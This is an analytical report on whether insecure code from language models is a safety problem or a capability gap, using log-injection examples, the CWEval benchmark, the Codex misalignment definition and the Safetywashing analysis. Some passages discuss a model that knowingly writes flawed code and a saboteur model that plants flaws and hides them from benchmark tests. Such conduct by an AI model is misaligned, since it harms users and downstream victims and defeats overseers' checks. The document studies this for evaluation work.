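# Is Secure Code Generation a Safety Property or a Capability?

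## Insecure code from language models and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write code on request. Much of that code does what the user asked but contains flaws that an attacker can exploit. One can treat this as a problem of AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, or as a gap in coding skill that will close as models improve. The choice determines whether people expect a fix from safety teams and the funders of safety research, or from the engineers who make each new model better at programming. It also determines which budget pays for the work.

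The mistake can be small, as in a function that records failed logins. This example comes from *pyscg-0022*, a Python secure-coding rule from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

```python
def log_authentication_failed(user):
    logging.warning("User login failed for: '%s'", user)
```

The function works. Given the name "guest", it writes one line to the log with the news that guest failed to log in. But `user` is whatever somebody typed into the login form, and the function copies it into the log unchanged. An attacker can type a name with a line break in the middle and, after the break, text that imitates a log entry. The log then holds two lines:

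```
WARNING:root:User login failed for: 'guest'
WARNING:root:User login failed for: 'administrator'
```

The second line is forged. Nobody tried to log in as administrator, but someone reading the log later cannot tell the line from a genuine entry. According to MITRE's *CWE-117*, the reference entry for this mistake, attackers can use forged entries to cover their tracks or frame someone else. If another program processes the log, stray characters can also corrupt the file and make it useless.

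The repair is a single step, which removes the line breaks before the name reaches the log:

```python
user = user.replace("\r", "").replace("\n", "")
```

GitHub's *Log Injection*, which documents a rule in the company's code scanner, recommends this kind of fix. OpenSSF's version instead escapes the name, so Python prints the line break as the visible characters `\n` and the entry stays on one line.

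Language models make the same mistake. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) read Python samples from several model families and found code that wrote incoming messages to the log unescaped, in lines such as `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"`. Human programmers make it too. In June 2025 the maintainers of Django, a Python web framework, patched logging code that had done the same with the path of each web request.

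A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* (CWE), maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a numbered catalogue of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. Log injection is CWE-117. HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) results from much the same omission, but the line breaks reach the header of a web response and give the attacker control of everything after them. In cross-site scripting (CWE-79), unescaped input ends up in a web page, and in path traversal (CWE-22), input selects a file that the programmer never meant to expose. Other entries cover memory and arithmetic errors typical of C, such as reading past the end of a buffer (CWE-125).

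A CWE number identifies the kind of mistake in a program but gives very little information about the damage it could cause. Django (2025) rated its own log-injection flaw as low severity because the danger arises only when other tools read the logs, while GitHub gives its log-injection rule a security severity of 7.8 out of 10. Scores that count insecure programs don't account for such differences in severity.

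This section covers insecure code that a model writes when a user asks for working software and does not mention security. It excludes requests for malware, where the user wants the harm and the model has to decide whether to refuse. It also excludes sabotage, where a model deliberately plants a flaw against the wishes of the person it works for.

### Static analysis and dynamic tests

A missing safeguard doesn't show when a program runs normally, so researchers have to check for it separately. Static analysis compares the source code with known insecure patterns without running it. MITRE describes the usual method as tracing data from "sources", where outside input enters a program, to "sinks", where that input could do damage. A call that writes to a log is a sink. Dynamic testing runs the program on an attack input and checks the result. A dynamic test of the login function would pass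 in a name with a line break and check the log for a forged entry.

A static tool can find only what its rules cover. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, has no check for log injection in the version that OpenSSF lists, so it would not flag the flaw in the login function or anywhere else. CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, has a rule for it, but GitHub rates the rule's precision as medium and includes it in only two of its broader query sets. Even a good rule can miss the flaw in the function above, because nothing in those two lines shows that `user` is untrusted input. MITRE rates static analysis as highly effective against log injection (CWE-117). That may well be true for a complete application, where the tool can analyze the login form as well as the logging code, but benchmarks for language models often ask for a short fragment, which may not show where the input comes from.

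Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, measured how much a scanner can miss. They wrote or collected 130 Python prompts covering 75 CWE types, each the beginning of a program that invites one weakness. They gave the prompts to GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, and InCoder, an openly available model. Then they checked the output with CodeQL, with Bandit and by reading it themselves, and counted the samples that contained the weakness the prompt invited.

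| Model | CodeQL | Bandit | Reading by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 24 (18.46%) | 14 (10.77%) | 96 (73.84%) |
| InCoder | 20 (15.38%) | 12 (9.23%) | 88 (67.69%) |

CodeQL flagged a quarter as many Copilot samples as the human readers did, even though the test favoured it. Siddiq and Santos had taken 36 of the prompts from examples in CodeQL's documentation.

Santos de Moura and colleagues cite the Copilot figures in their case for dynamic tests, but the figures support it only indirectly. Siddiq and Santos compared scanners with the judgement of human reviewers, who knew which weakness to look for in each sample. They did not attack the programs, and some of the code that the reviewers marked as vulnerable may not have worked. Some static tools also miss less. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that the detector in CyberSecEval, another early benchmark, catches 79% of the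 samples that people labelled insecure. Still, a low count from a scanner is weak evidence that code is secure.

Static scanners also raise false alarms over code that merely resembles a vulnerable pattern. Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues chose dynamic tests for *Smarter, but Not Safer* partly for this reason. A successful attack on a running program shows that the flaw is real.

Dynamic tests can miss vulnerabilities too, because a program that withstands the attack in the test may be vulnerable to another. Someone also has to write a suitable attack for every task. In the results of such a benchmark, "secure" means that the program passed the security tests for the weakness under study, so the true share of vulnerable programs could be higher.

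Published rates of insecure code vary widely because studies measure it in so many ways. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite two large studies. Tihanyi and colleagues used formal verification, which checks a program's behaviour by mathematical proof, on 331,000 C programs from nine models and found that at least 62.07% were vulnerable. Toth and colleagues found exploitable flaws in at least 11.16% of 2,500 websites that GPT-4 wrote in PHP. The two studies used different languages, models and methods, so their rates cannot be used to compare models.

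### The CWEval benchmark

A function that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, so a test for security alone would pass it. A useful score must also show that the code works. CWEval, the benchmark that both Cannavale and colleagues and Santos de Moura and colleagues used, therefore applies two tests to every program, one for whether it works and one for whether it is secure.

It contains 119 tasks, which cover 31 CWEs in five programming languages: C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. In each task the model receives the start of a source file, with the name and arguments of a function, a comment on what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. The model writes the rest. The task always involves an operation where security matters, such as writing to a log or unpacking an archive, but the description does not bring security up. (CWEval also offers prompts with an instruction to write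 secure code; Santos de Moura and colleagues left them out, because they wanted to see what developers get when they do not ask.)

A functional test suite then checks whether the program does its job, and a security test runs it on an input crafted to trigger the weakness. The benchmark records the two results separately, so a program can pass either test and fail the other. Each task also has two reference solutions. One passes only the functional test and the other passes both, which shows that the task has a secure solution and that the security test can distinguish it from an insecure one.

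From here on, *functional code* means code that passes the tests of its intended behaviour, whether or not it is secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues prefer the term "functionally plausible" because a program can pass a test suite and still be wrong.

One limit of the design is that each task is a single function on its own, whereas in real projects the surrounding software might supply a safeguard or remove one. Another is that several CWEs have only one or two tasks. A model's result on log injection, for example, comes from a handful of small functions and should not be treated as a general rate.

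### Four measures

A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so researchers request each program many times. Santos de Moura and colleagues drew 100 samples per task from each model, and Cannavale and colleagues drew ten. Four measures summarise the results. CWEval introduced *func@k* and *func-sec@k*, and Cannavale and colleagues added the other two.

Func@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is functional, averaged over all tasks. Func-sec@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is both functional and secure, averaged in the same way. Suppose that a researcher draws *n* samples for task *i*, of which *p<sub>i</sub>* are functional and *b<sub>i</sub>* are both functional and secure. With *T* tasks, the estimates are

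$$
\text{func@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-p_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right],
\qquad
\text{func-sec@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-b_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].
$$

The fraction's denominator is the number of ways to pick k samples out of *n*, and its numerator is the number of those picks that contain no success. Subtracting the fraction from one gives the share of picks with at least one success. At k = 1, the formula reduces to the success rate, *p<sub>i</sub>*/*n* or *b<sub>i</sub>*/*n*.

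The formula above is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true probability. For larger k, computing 1 − (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*/*n*)<sup>k</sup> from the success rate instead gives an estimate that is too low on average.

The *functionality-security gap* is the difference between the two scores, and the *conditional vulnerability rate* is the share of functional samples that are insecure:

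$$
\text{gap}(k) = \text{func@}k - \text{func-sec@}k,
\qquad
\text{conditional vulnerability rate} = \frac{p-b}{p}.
$$

Here *p* and *b* are totals over any chosen group of tasks, such as all the tasks for one CWE or one language. The rate is undefined if a model produces no functional code for the group.

If a model generates 100 samples for one task, and 80 are functional and 48 of those are also secure, then func@1 is 0.80 and func-sec@1 is 0.48. The gap at k = 1 is 0.32 because 32 of the 100 samples work but are vulnerable. A developer who asks once and keeps the code only if it passes the functional tests has a 32% chance of ending up with a vulnerable program. The conditional vulnerability rate is the chance that code is vulnerable given that it passed those tests, which here is 32 out of 80, or 40%.

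The gap shrinks if the developer asks more than once. At k = 2, func@k rises to about 0.96 and func-sec@k to about 0.73, which leaves a gap of 0.23. At k = 10 the gap is only about 0.001, because ten attempts almost always include a secure one. The model's working code is no more likely to be secure than before, since the conditional rate is still 0.40. The developer benefits from the extra attempts only if somebody recognises the secure version among the ten.

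High values of k can also distinguish between models that score the same at k = 1. Suppose two models both score 0.80 for functional code and 0.48 for code that is both functional and secure. The first has these same success rates on every task. The second's functional programs are always secure on 60% of the tasks and always insecure on the other 40%. At k = 50, the first model's gap has disappeared, while the second's has risen to 0.40 because it never produces a secure program on 40% of the tasks, however many attempts it makes. Santos de Moura and colleagues report k = 1 to represent the single answer that a developer typically accepts, and k = 50 to estimate whether the model can produce a secure solution at all.

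Cannavale and colleagues tested twelve models on log injection (CWE-117) and found a conditional vulnerability rate of 1.00 for all of them, meaning that whenever the code worked, an attacker could forge log entries.

At k = 1, when all tasks are included and each has the same number of samples, the gap equals func@1 times the conditional vulnerability rate (in the example, 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32). A change in the gap can therefore come from a change in how often the code works, in how often working code is insecure, or in both.

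## Three tests for telling a safety property from a capability

People who disagree about whether insecure code is a safety problem often apply different tests without stating them, so they can agree on every fact about a model and still classify its failures differently. Under the *disposition test*, insecure code is a safety problem if the model could have written secure code and did not. Under the *correlation test*, it is a safety problem if it persists as models' general capability improves. Under the *consequence test*, it is a safety problem if it harms people, whatever the cause.

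### Ability and disposition

A disposition is what a model does by default, rather than what it can do. Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew this distinction in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on Codex, a precursor of the model behind GitHub Copilot. Informally, they call a model misaligned if it can do what people want but does something else. If it lacks the ability, "it is just incompetent".

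Appendix E of the paper gives conditions that an experiment can check. A model is "intent misaligned" if it produces output B when the user would prefer output A, is capable of producing A, and is capable of telling whether the user wants A or B. In the login example, A is the function that removes the line breaks from the name before logging it, and B is the function that copies the name into the log unchanged.

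The appendix counts "latent" abilities, which a model does not normally show. A researcher can demonstrate one by bringing it out with a better prompt or with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on far less data than it originally learned from. Success at a harder task that requires the ability also counts as evidence. So a model that removes the line breaks only when the prompt mentions security has the ability. Its default answer is misaligned if the model can also tell that the user would want the secure version.

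Fine-tuning makes the boundary hard to draw. A few hundred examples of properly escaped log messages might reveal a skill the model already had or teach it a new one. Chen and colleagues give no threshold for telling these cases apart. They offer their conditions as sufficient for misalignment, not as a complete definition, and admit in a footnote that the definition has problems.

A lucky success isn't an ability either. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Reliability matters for the scores in the previous section because a model can sometimes score well by chance. Suppose a model chooses between a secure and an insecure setting at random and picks the secure one a tenth of the time. In 50 samples, it has a more than 99%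 chance of producing at least one secure program. Its func-sec@50 will be close to 1 if the code otherwise works, even though the model can't tell which setting is secure. A high score at k = 50 is good evidence of ability only where a secure answer is hard to reach by chance.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, makes a similar division based on what the AI system knows. It defines misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake as the system causing harm without knowing that its output would lead to it. Its example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. The paper uses "know" very broadly, so even an "instinctive" bias acquired in training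 can count as misalignment.

Their remedies for mistakes include improving the AI's capabilities, which is why the distinction matters for secure coding. If a model writes injectable logging code because it doesn't know about log injection, a more knowledgeable model is a reasonable fix, but more knowledge may not help if it already knows.

### The Codex encryption experiment

Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment on insecure code. They asked Codex models of several sizes for Python code that creates RSA keys or sets up AES encryption. A library does the mathematics for both of these standard encryption methods, but the programmer chooses the settings, and a bad choice leaves the data poorly protected even though the program runs normally.

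The experiment counted two choices as clearly insecure:

- an RSA key shorter than 2048 bits, because shorter keys are easier to break;
- AES in ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible to an eavesdropper.

Chen and colleagues chose these settings because cryptographers agree that programmers should generally avoid them, and because a script can check for them. They drew five prompts across different libraries from a database of Python vulnerabilities and generated about 30,000 samples. They then removed some samples they expected to crash, since models of different sizes differ in how often their code runs.

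Models of all sizes frequently chose insecure settings. Samples that passed the check could still be insecure, because the script looked only for these two errors. The largest model had roughly ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but Chen and colleagues saw no robust trend with size. They took this to suggest that insecure code, "at least in this case, is an alignment issue".

That conclusion does not follow from their own definition. The error rate could be flat because the models knew which settings were secure and did not use the knowledge, or because none of them knew. Codex learned from public code on GitHub, which contains plenty of insecure examples, and a model ten times larger trained on the same code may pick up the same bad habits without learning that they are bad. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to test for the ability, for instance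 by asking the same models for a secure key or asking which of two settings is safer. They report no such comparison for encryption.

Writing 2048 instead of 1024 takes no skill, and the models did not choose badly every time, so they can write a safe key length. This does not show that they can choose one on purpose, which requires knowing which lengths are safe, because a model that picked lengths at random would also get some right. The definition does not specify which of these two tasks the experimenter should test.

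The evidence is also thin. A test with five prompts and a tenfold range of model sizes could easily miss a modest trend, and Chen and colleagues called for a larger study of more common vulnerabilities.

Another experiment in the same paper makes a much better case for misalignment, though it concerns ordinary bugs. Chen and colleagues gave models 158 short Python problems, each preceded by three worked examples that were either correct or contained subtle bugs. The models wrote worse code after the buggy examples, although their results on the same problems after correct examples showed that they could do better. The difference grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

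The argument still has gaps. To meet the second condition of their definition, Chen and colleagues assumed, without testing, that a little fine-tuning would enable the model to recognise the instruction. They also considered whether the buggy examples had simply confused the models, but thought this unlikely because the training data was full of bugs of the same kind.

Their explanation is that Codex learned to continue text the way similar text usually continues, so it follows buggy code with more buggy code. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, wrote in his *Alignment Newsletter* that the experiment captured what people should expect from dangerously misaligned systems, which will "know" how to do what we want but won't be "motivated" to do it. A reader objected that a model trained to continue text is working as intended when it continues buggy code with buggy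 code. Shah answered that he cared whether the model solved his problem, whatever it was trained for, and that he had not meant to ascribe goals to it.

Shah seems right about the definition, which depends only on what the model outputs, what it could output and what the user would prefer. The reader's objection is also weaker for today's coding assistants, because developers train them to follow instructions as well as to continue text.

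### Correlation with capability

Under the correlation test, a property is distinct from capability only if it does not rise as models become generally more capable. Critics of safety benchmarks use this test to detect *safetywashing*, which means presenting general capability gains as safety progress.

Chen and colleagues defined misalignment by disposition, but in the encryption experiment they diagnosed it by something close to correlation. They explain in the appendix that they were looking for problems that will not improve, or may even get worse, as models become more capable, and they describe misalignment as one set of such problems. But other problems can also persist as models grow, such as ignorance caused by gaps in the training data. The flat trend is therefore some evidence that insecure encryption settings were distinct from capability over that range of models, but it doesn't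 show that the models could have done better.

### Harm to people

The tests of ability and correlation don't measure how much damage the code causes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, a view they call the Safety Conception.

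Their definition covers research projects. If we extend it to models, a safety property is one whose failure harms people. Secure coding qualifies, because insecure code can let an attacker forge a log entry that frames an innocent administrator. The harm to the administrator is the same whether the model didn't know how to prevent the forgery or knew how and didn't.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also defines safety by outcomes, but only includes whether an AI system reliably avoids harmful outcomes in "non-adversarial environments". This definition is hard to apply to insecure code. The user who requests the code is not an adversary, and nobody has attacked the model, but the harm comes later, when somebody attacks the program. Secure coding counts as safety if the environment is the conversation in which the model writes the code, but perhaps not if it is the network where the code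 runs.

A bigger problem is that the consequence test counts most of software quality as safety. A rounding error in a payroll program can leave people underpaid, and a crash in a hospital's scheduling system can delay treatment, even if neither program has a vulnerability. If causing harm is enough to make a flaw a safety problem, then func@k is also a safety score, and every improvement in a model's programming is progress in safety.

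Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the complaint that their definition is too liberal, and reply that it excludes much AI ethics research, such as work on the legitimacy of power, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on ways for technology to help people flourish. This answers the charge that everything in AI ethics would count as safety, but it doesn't help to separate secure code from correct code, since failures of either can cause harm. They also accept that work can belong to several disciplines at once, so on their view secure coding could be both a safety problem and an ordinary engineering problem.

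One way to narrow the test is to count only severe harm. Shah and colleagues set the threshold at incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and they leave mistakes out of their plan because they think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause harm on that scale. Forged entries in one company's log fall far below that threshold. A flaw that a popular model repeats in thousands of programs, including some that control power or water supplies, might reach it.

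Severity depends on where the code runs. The same logging function may be harmless in a student's exercise and serious in a bank, and a benchmark that tests the function on its own cannot measure that difference. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object more generally to limiting safety research to severe harms. They argue that small and catastrophic harms often have the same causes, so a field that studies only catastrophes will miss useful work. They would use severity to help prioritize projects, but not to decide which ones count as safety research.

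Counting only harm to third parties, meaning people other than the user who asked for the code, would also narrow the test. It would remove some trivial cases but would not separate security from the rest of software quality. The restriction has some merit, because the owner of a program that crashes usually notices and has a reason to fix it, while the owner of one that leaks customers' data may not notice for months, and the customers had no say in which model wrote it. But the payroll error also hurts third parties, and a vulnerability in a script that somebody runs only on their own computer may hurt nobody else.

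Vulnerabilities seem more distinctive for being hard to see. A vulnerable program can pass all its functional tests, so users who judge a model by whether its code works put little pressure on developers to make the code secure. This is a reason to expect developers to neglect security, whether the resulting harms are small or large.

### Four hard cases

The tests give different results most clearly when different models write the same flaw for different reasons. Suppose four models produce the insecure login function from the previous section. The first has never learned about log injection. The second recognizes the flaw when shown the code, but writes it anyway. The third plants the flaw on purpose. This is sabotage, which is outside the ordinary failures discussed here, but it marks one end of the range. The fourth leaves out the safeguard because the user asked for a quick prototype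 to throw away tomorrow.

| Why the model writes the flaw | Disposition test | Correlation test | Consequence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks the knowledge | Capability | Capability, if more capable models acquire the knowledge | Safety |
| It spots the flaw when asked but writes it anyway | Safety | Depends on whether more capable models do this less | Safety |
| It plants the flaw knowingly | Safety | Unclear, as a more capable model may hide the flaw better | Safety |
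| The user wants a throwaway prototype | No failure | Unclear, as a benchmark would still count the code as insecure | No failure, unless the prototype goes into use |

The correlation column contains many conditions because correlation is measured across a group of models, so you can't apply that test to a single model or piece of code.

The tests differ most clearly on a model that lacks the relevant security knowledge. Under the disposition test, the model is incompetent and the remedy is a better model. Under the consequence test, the flaw in its code is a safety failure because an attacker can still exploit it. The correlation test usually gives the same result as the disposition test, except when every model lacks knowledge of a weakness. Security then does not improve with general capability, so the correlation test counts it as distinct from capability even though the cause is ignorance.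 Log injection might be an example. In the results of Cannavale and colleagues, all twelve models wrote vulnerable code whenever their code worked, which would be expected if all of them lacked knowledge of the weakness or if all of them had it and did not use it.

When a model appears to spot a flaw but writes it anyway, a researcher first has to establish that it can recognise the flaw. A model that answers "yes" whenever someone asks whether code is vulnerable will appear to recognise every flaw, so the test also needs secure programs on which the right answer is "no". Recognising a flaw also differs from being able to repair it. The difference is small for log injection, where the repair is one line, but in a larger program a model might see that something is wrong with the way users log in and still be unable to fix it. Evidence on how often models fail to use abilities they have comes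 later in the report.

The disposition and consequence tests agree on deliberate sabotage, but the correlation test can mislead. A more capable saboteur may plant flaws that the benchmark's security tests do not detect. Its measured security would then rise with its capability, and by the correlation test, the improvement would look like a by-product of general progress while the real problem grew worse.

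The prototype is difficult because the answer depends on what the user wants. Most people would prefer secure code if everything else were equal, but often it isn't. Someone who wants to try out an idea this afternoon may reasonably prefer twenty lines without a proper login system to two hundred lines with one. They would be very unlikely to object to one extra line that cleans up a log message. CWEval's standard prompts don't specify whether the code is for a prototype or a product, so the benchmark marks a program as insecure even if its user would not have cared.

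Prototypes also tend to stay in use. If the user puts this one online and customers sign up, those customers bear the risk of a choice that was reasonable when the user made it. That counts as a safety failure under the consequence test, even though the model did what the user wanted. Chen and colleagues' definition is based on the user's preference, so under it the model is not misaligned. Shah and colleagues use the developer's intent instead, and a developer may well want its model to add the safeguard, or at least mention that it is missing, even when the user is in a hurry.

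## How the safetywashing critique separates safety from capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) turned the correlation test into a calculation in *Safetywashing*. They wanted to identify *differential safety progress*, or improvement in a safety property beyond what general capability gains would bring.

One example in "Safetywashing" concerns BBQ, a test of social bias with two kinds of question. In the ambiguous kind, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so a model that names a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. In the disambiguated kind, the passage contains the answer, so the question mostly tests reading. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

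Safetywashing can happen without any intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues describe how work can pass as safety research because a safety team did it, because a company wants to look responsible, or because a grantmaker funds safety.

### How the calculation works

Ren and colleagues analyzed 26 chat models, which developers had fine-tuned to hold conversations and follow instructions. They then repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which lack that training. They ran each model on twelve general benchmarks on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. None of the benchmarks requires writing a program.

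The results form a matrix *B* with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The researchers rescale every column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not outweigh the rest. They then find the first principal component, *PC*<sub>1</sub>, which is a set of weights, one for each benchmark. Among all weightings of the same overall size, it is the one under which the models' combined scores vary most. The *capabilities score* of model *i* is its combined score under those weights:

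$$
\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i .
$$

This one number captures 70.8% of the variance in the matrix for the chat models and 78.3% for the base models. The chat models' scores range from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. A score is meaningful only relative to the other models in the set.

A plain average would probably have worked as well as the principal component. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarises the paper on the forum LessWrong, where a reader called shash42 asked why the paper had not used an average. The co-author adamk replied that the principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that distinguish better between models, but expected an average to lead to very similar conclusions.

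The next step compares the capabilities score with a safety benchmark. The researchers orient the benchmark so that a higher score always means a safer model, rank the models on both scores, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If there are no ties, the formula is

$$
\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},
$$

where *m* is the number of models and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite rankings give −1. Ren and colleagues write the result as a percentage, so a *capabilities correlation* of 80% means a coefficient of 0.80.

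The capabilities score depends on which benchmarks go into it, so *Safetywashing* also correlates each safety benchmark with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Where no figure was published, the paper estimates compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Published and estimated figures together cover 21 of the 26 chat models. Among base models, compute and the capabilities score have a correlation of 96.5%.

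"Safetywashing" bases its standard for a high correlation on tests meant to measure similar things. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. The general capability benchmarks in the study correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark whose correlation with general capability falls in this range is about as closely related to it as the capability benchmarks are to each other. The paper treats correlations below 40% as low.

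These figures are rough because 26 models is a small sample. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 40% has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 70%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes the models are unrelated and eight of them belong to the Qwen-1.5 family.

### Results for the models of 2024

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The table gives some of the results for chat models.

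| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
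| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Jailbreaks: GCG | Resists computer-optimised strings of text | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Jailbreaks: human-written | Resists prompts that people have devised | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Jailbreaks: TAP | Resists prompts that another model refines | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion back | −66.8% | −66.8% |
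| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% | −85.7% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The table includes QuALITY because researchers had used it in work on scalable oversight, which tries to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They had also used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, for this purpose. GPQA has a 77.7% correlation with capability, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) later used it as part of its measure of capability.

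WMDP is a knowledge test with its score inverted, so a model does well by getting questions wrong. Its correlation with capability is −86.0%, about as strong as that of ETHICS but in the opposite direction, and Ren and colleagues call the negative sign obvious. The negative correlation shows that a developer can't raise the WMDP score by making a model more capable. This rules out safetywashing by that route, but it doesn't show that hazardous knowledge and general knowledge are separate.

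Ren and colleagues also use the results to criticize abstract arguments about what counts as safety. Researchers had long debated whether robustness to adversarial inputs is a safety problem or will come with intelligence, but the measured correlations differ by benchmark. ANLI, a set of language questions written to fool the models of its day, correlates with capability at 81.5%, while the three jailbreak tests have negative correlations, although people had defended both kinds of research with much the same arguments. The paper concludes that intuition predicts these correlations poorly and that researchers have to measure them.

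All these models are now old, and the main analysis left out closed models such as GPT-4o. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive later study, ran 53 open and closed models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. It tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept rank models alike. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, behaved more like a reasoning test than a bias test. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models from before and after October 2024, and the findings held for both groups.

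They also found exceptions. Scores on refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model turns down harmful requests, were strongly inversely related to scores on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether it answers harmless ones. A model that simply refuses more requests scores higher on the first kind and lower on the second.

### Knowledge and propensity

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration. The sycophancy test and MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which a model can seek power or do harm, measure *propensities*, or dispositions. ETHICS scores have a high positive correlation with capability, while scores on the other two correlate negatively (−49.9% for MACHIAVELLI's main score). Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of ethical knowledge mostly measure capability and that tests of propensity may not, which would be a convenient rule for classifying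 new benchmarks.

"Safetywashing" argues that intuitive distinctions between safety and capability "should never be relied upon or taken seriously", especially without empirical testing.

The critique's own data contain a counterexample. TruthfulQA was designed to measure a tendency, how readily a model repeats popular falsehoods, yet its multiple-choice version correlates with capability at 81.2%. When chat models write their own answers, the correlation for truthfulness falls to 32.8%, but a model can count as truthful here by replying that it has no comment. If the score also requires answers to be informative, the correlation rises to 72.9%. Whether truthfulness looks like a capability therefore depends partly on whether the benchmark gives credit for non-answers.

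The format of a test can also matter. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by another model, tend to rank models alike, and that shared format predicted similar rankings better than shared concept did. Knowledge tests are more often multiple choice, which could explain some of the apparent difference between knowledge and propensity. Format can't be the whole explanation, because both halves of BBQ are multiple choice, yet Ren and colleagues found correlations of −37.3% for the ambiguous half and 76.8% for the other.

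Later benchmarks built to isolate propensities mostly support the distinction. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests separately whether a model's beliefs are accurate and whether it contradicts them under pressure to lie. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated with training compute at 87.3%, but larger models were not reliably more honest, and none of the leading models in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to misuse dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the comparison, had one of the strongest unsafe tendencies, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also rated highly for quality, was far less prone to misbehave.

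### Calibration and the choice of score

The paper's clearest example of a score that can mix safety with capability comes from calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it is 70% confident, it is right 70% of the time. Researchers commonly measure calibration with two scores, and lower is better for both. *RMS calibration error* is the square root of the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the actual outcomes.

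Ren and colleagues reversed the signs so that higher meant better and correlated each measure with accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5% and RMS calibration error at 20.1%. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. So whether calibration looks like a by-product of capability or a separate property depends on the measure.

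A short derivation explains why. Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence *c*, and let *p* be the share of them that are right. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average squared error is

$$
p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (p-c)^2 + p(1-p).
$$

Averaging over all levels of confidence gives the Brier score for the model's chosen answers:

$$
\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(p-c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]}_{\text{refinement}} .
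$$

The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The refinement term shrinks towards zero as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, and it does not measure whether the model's confidence is appropriate.

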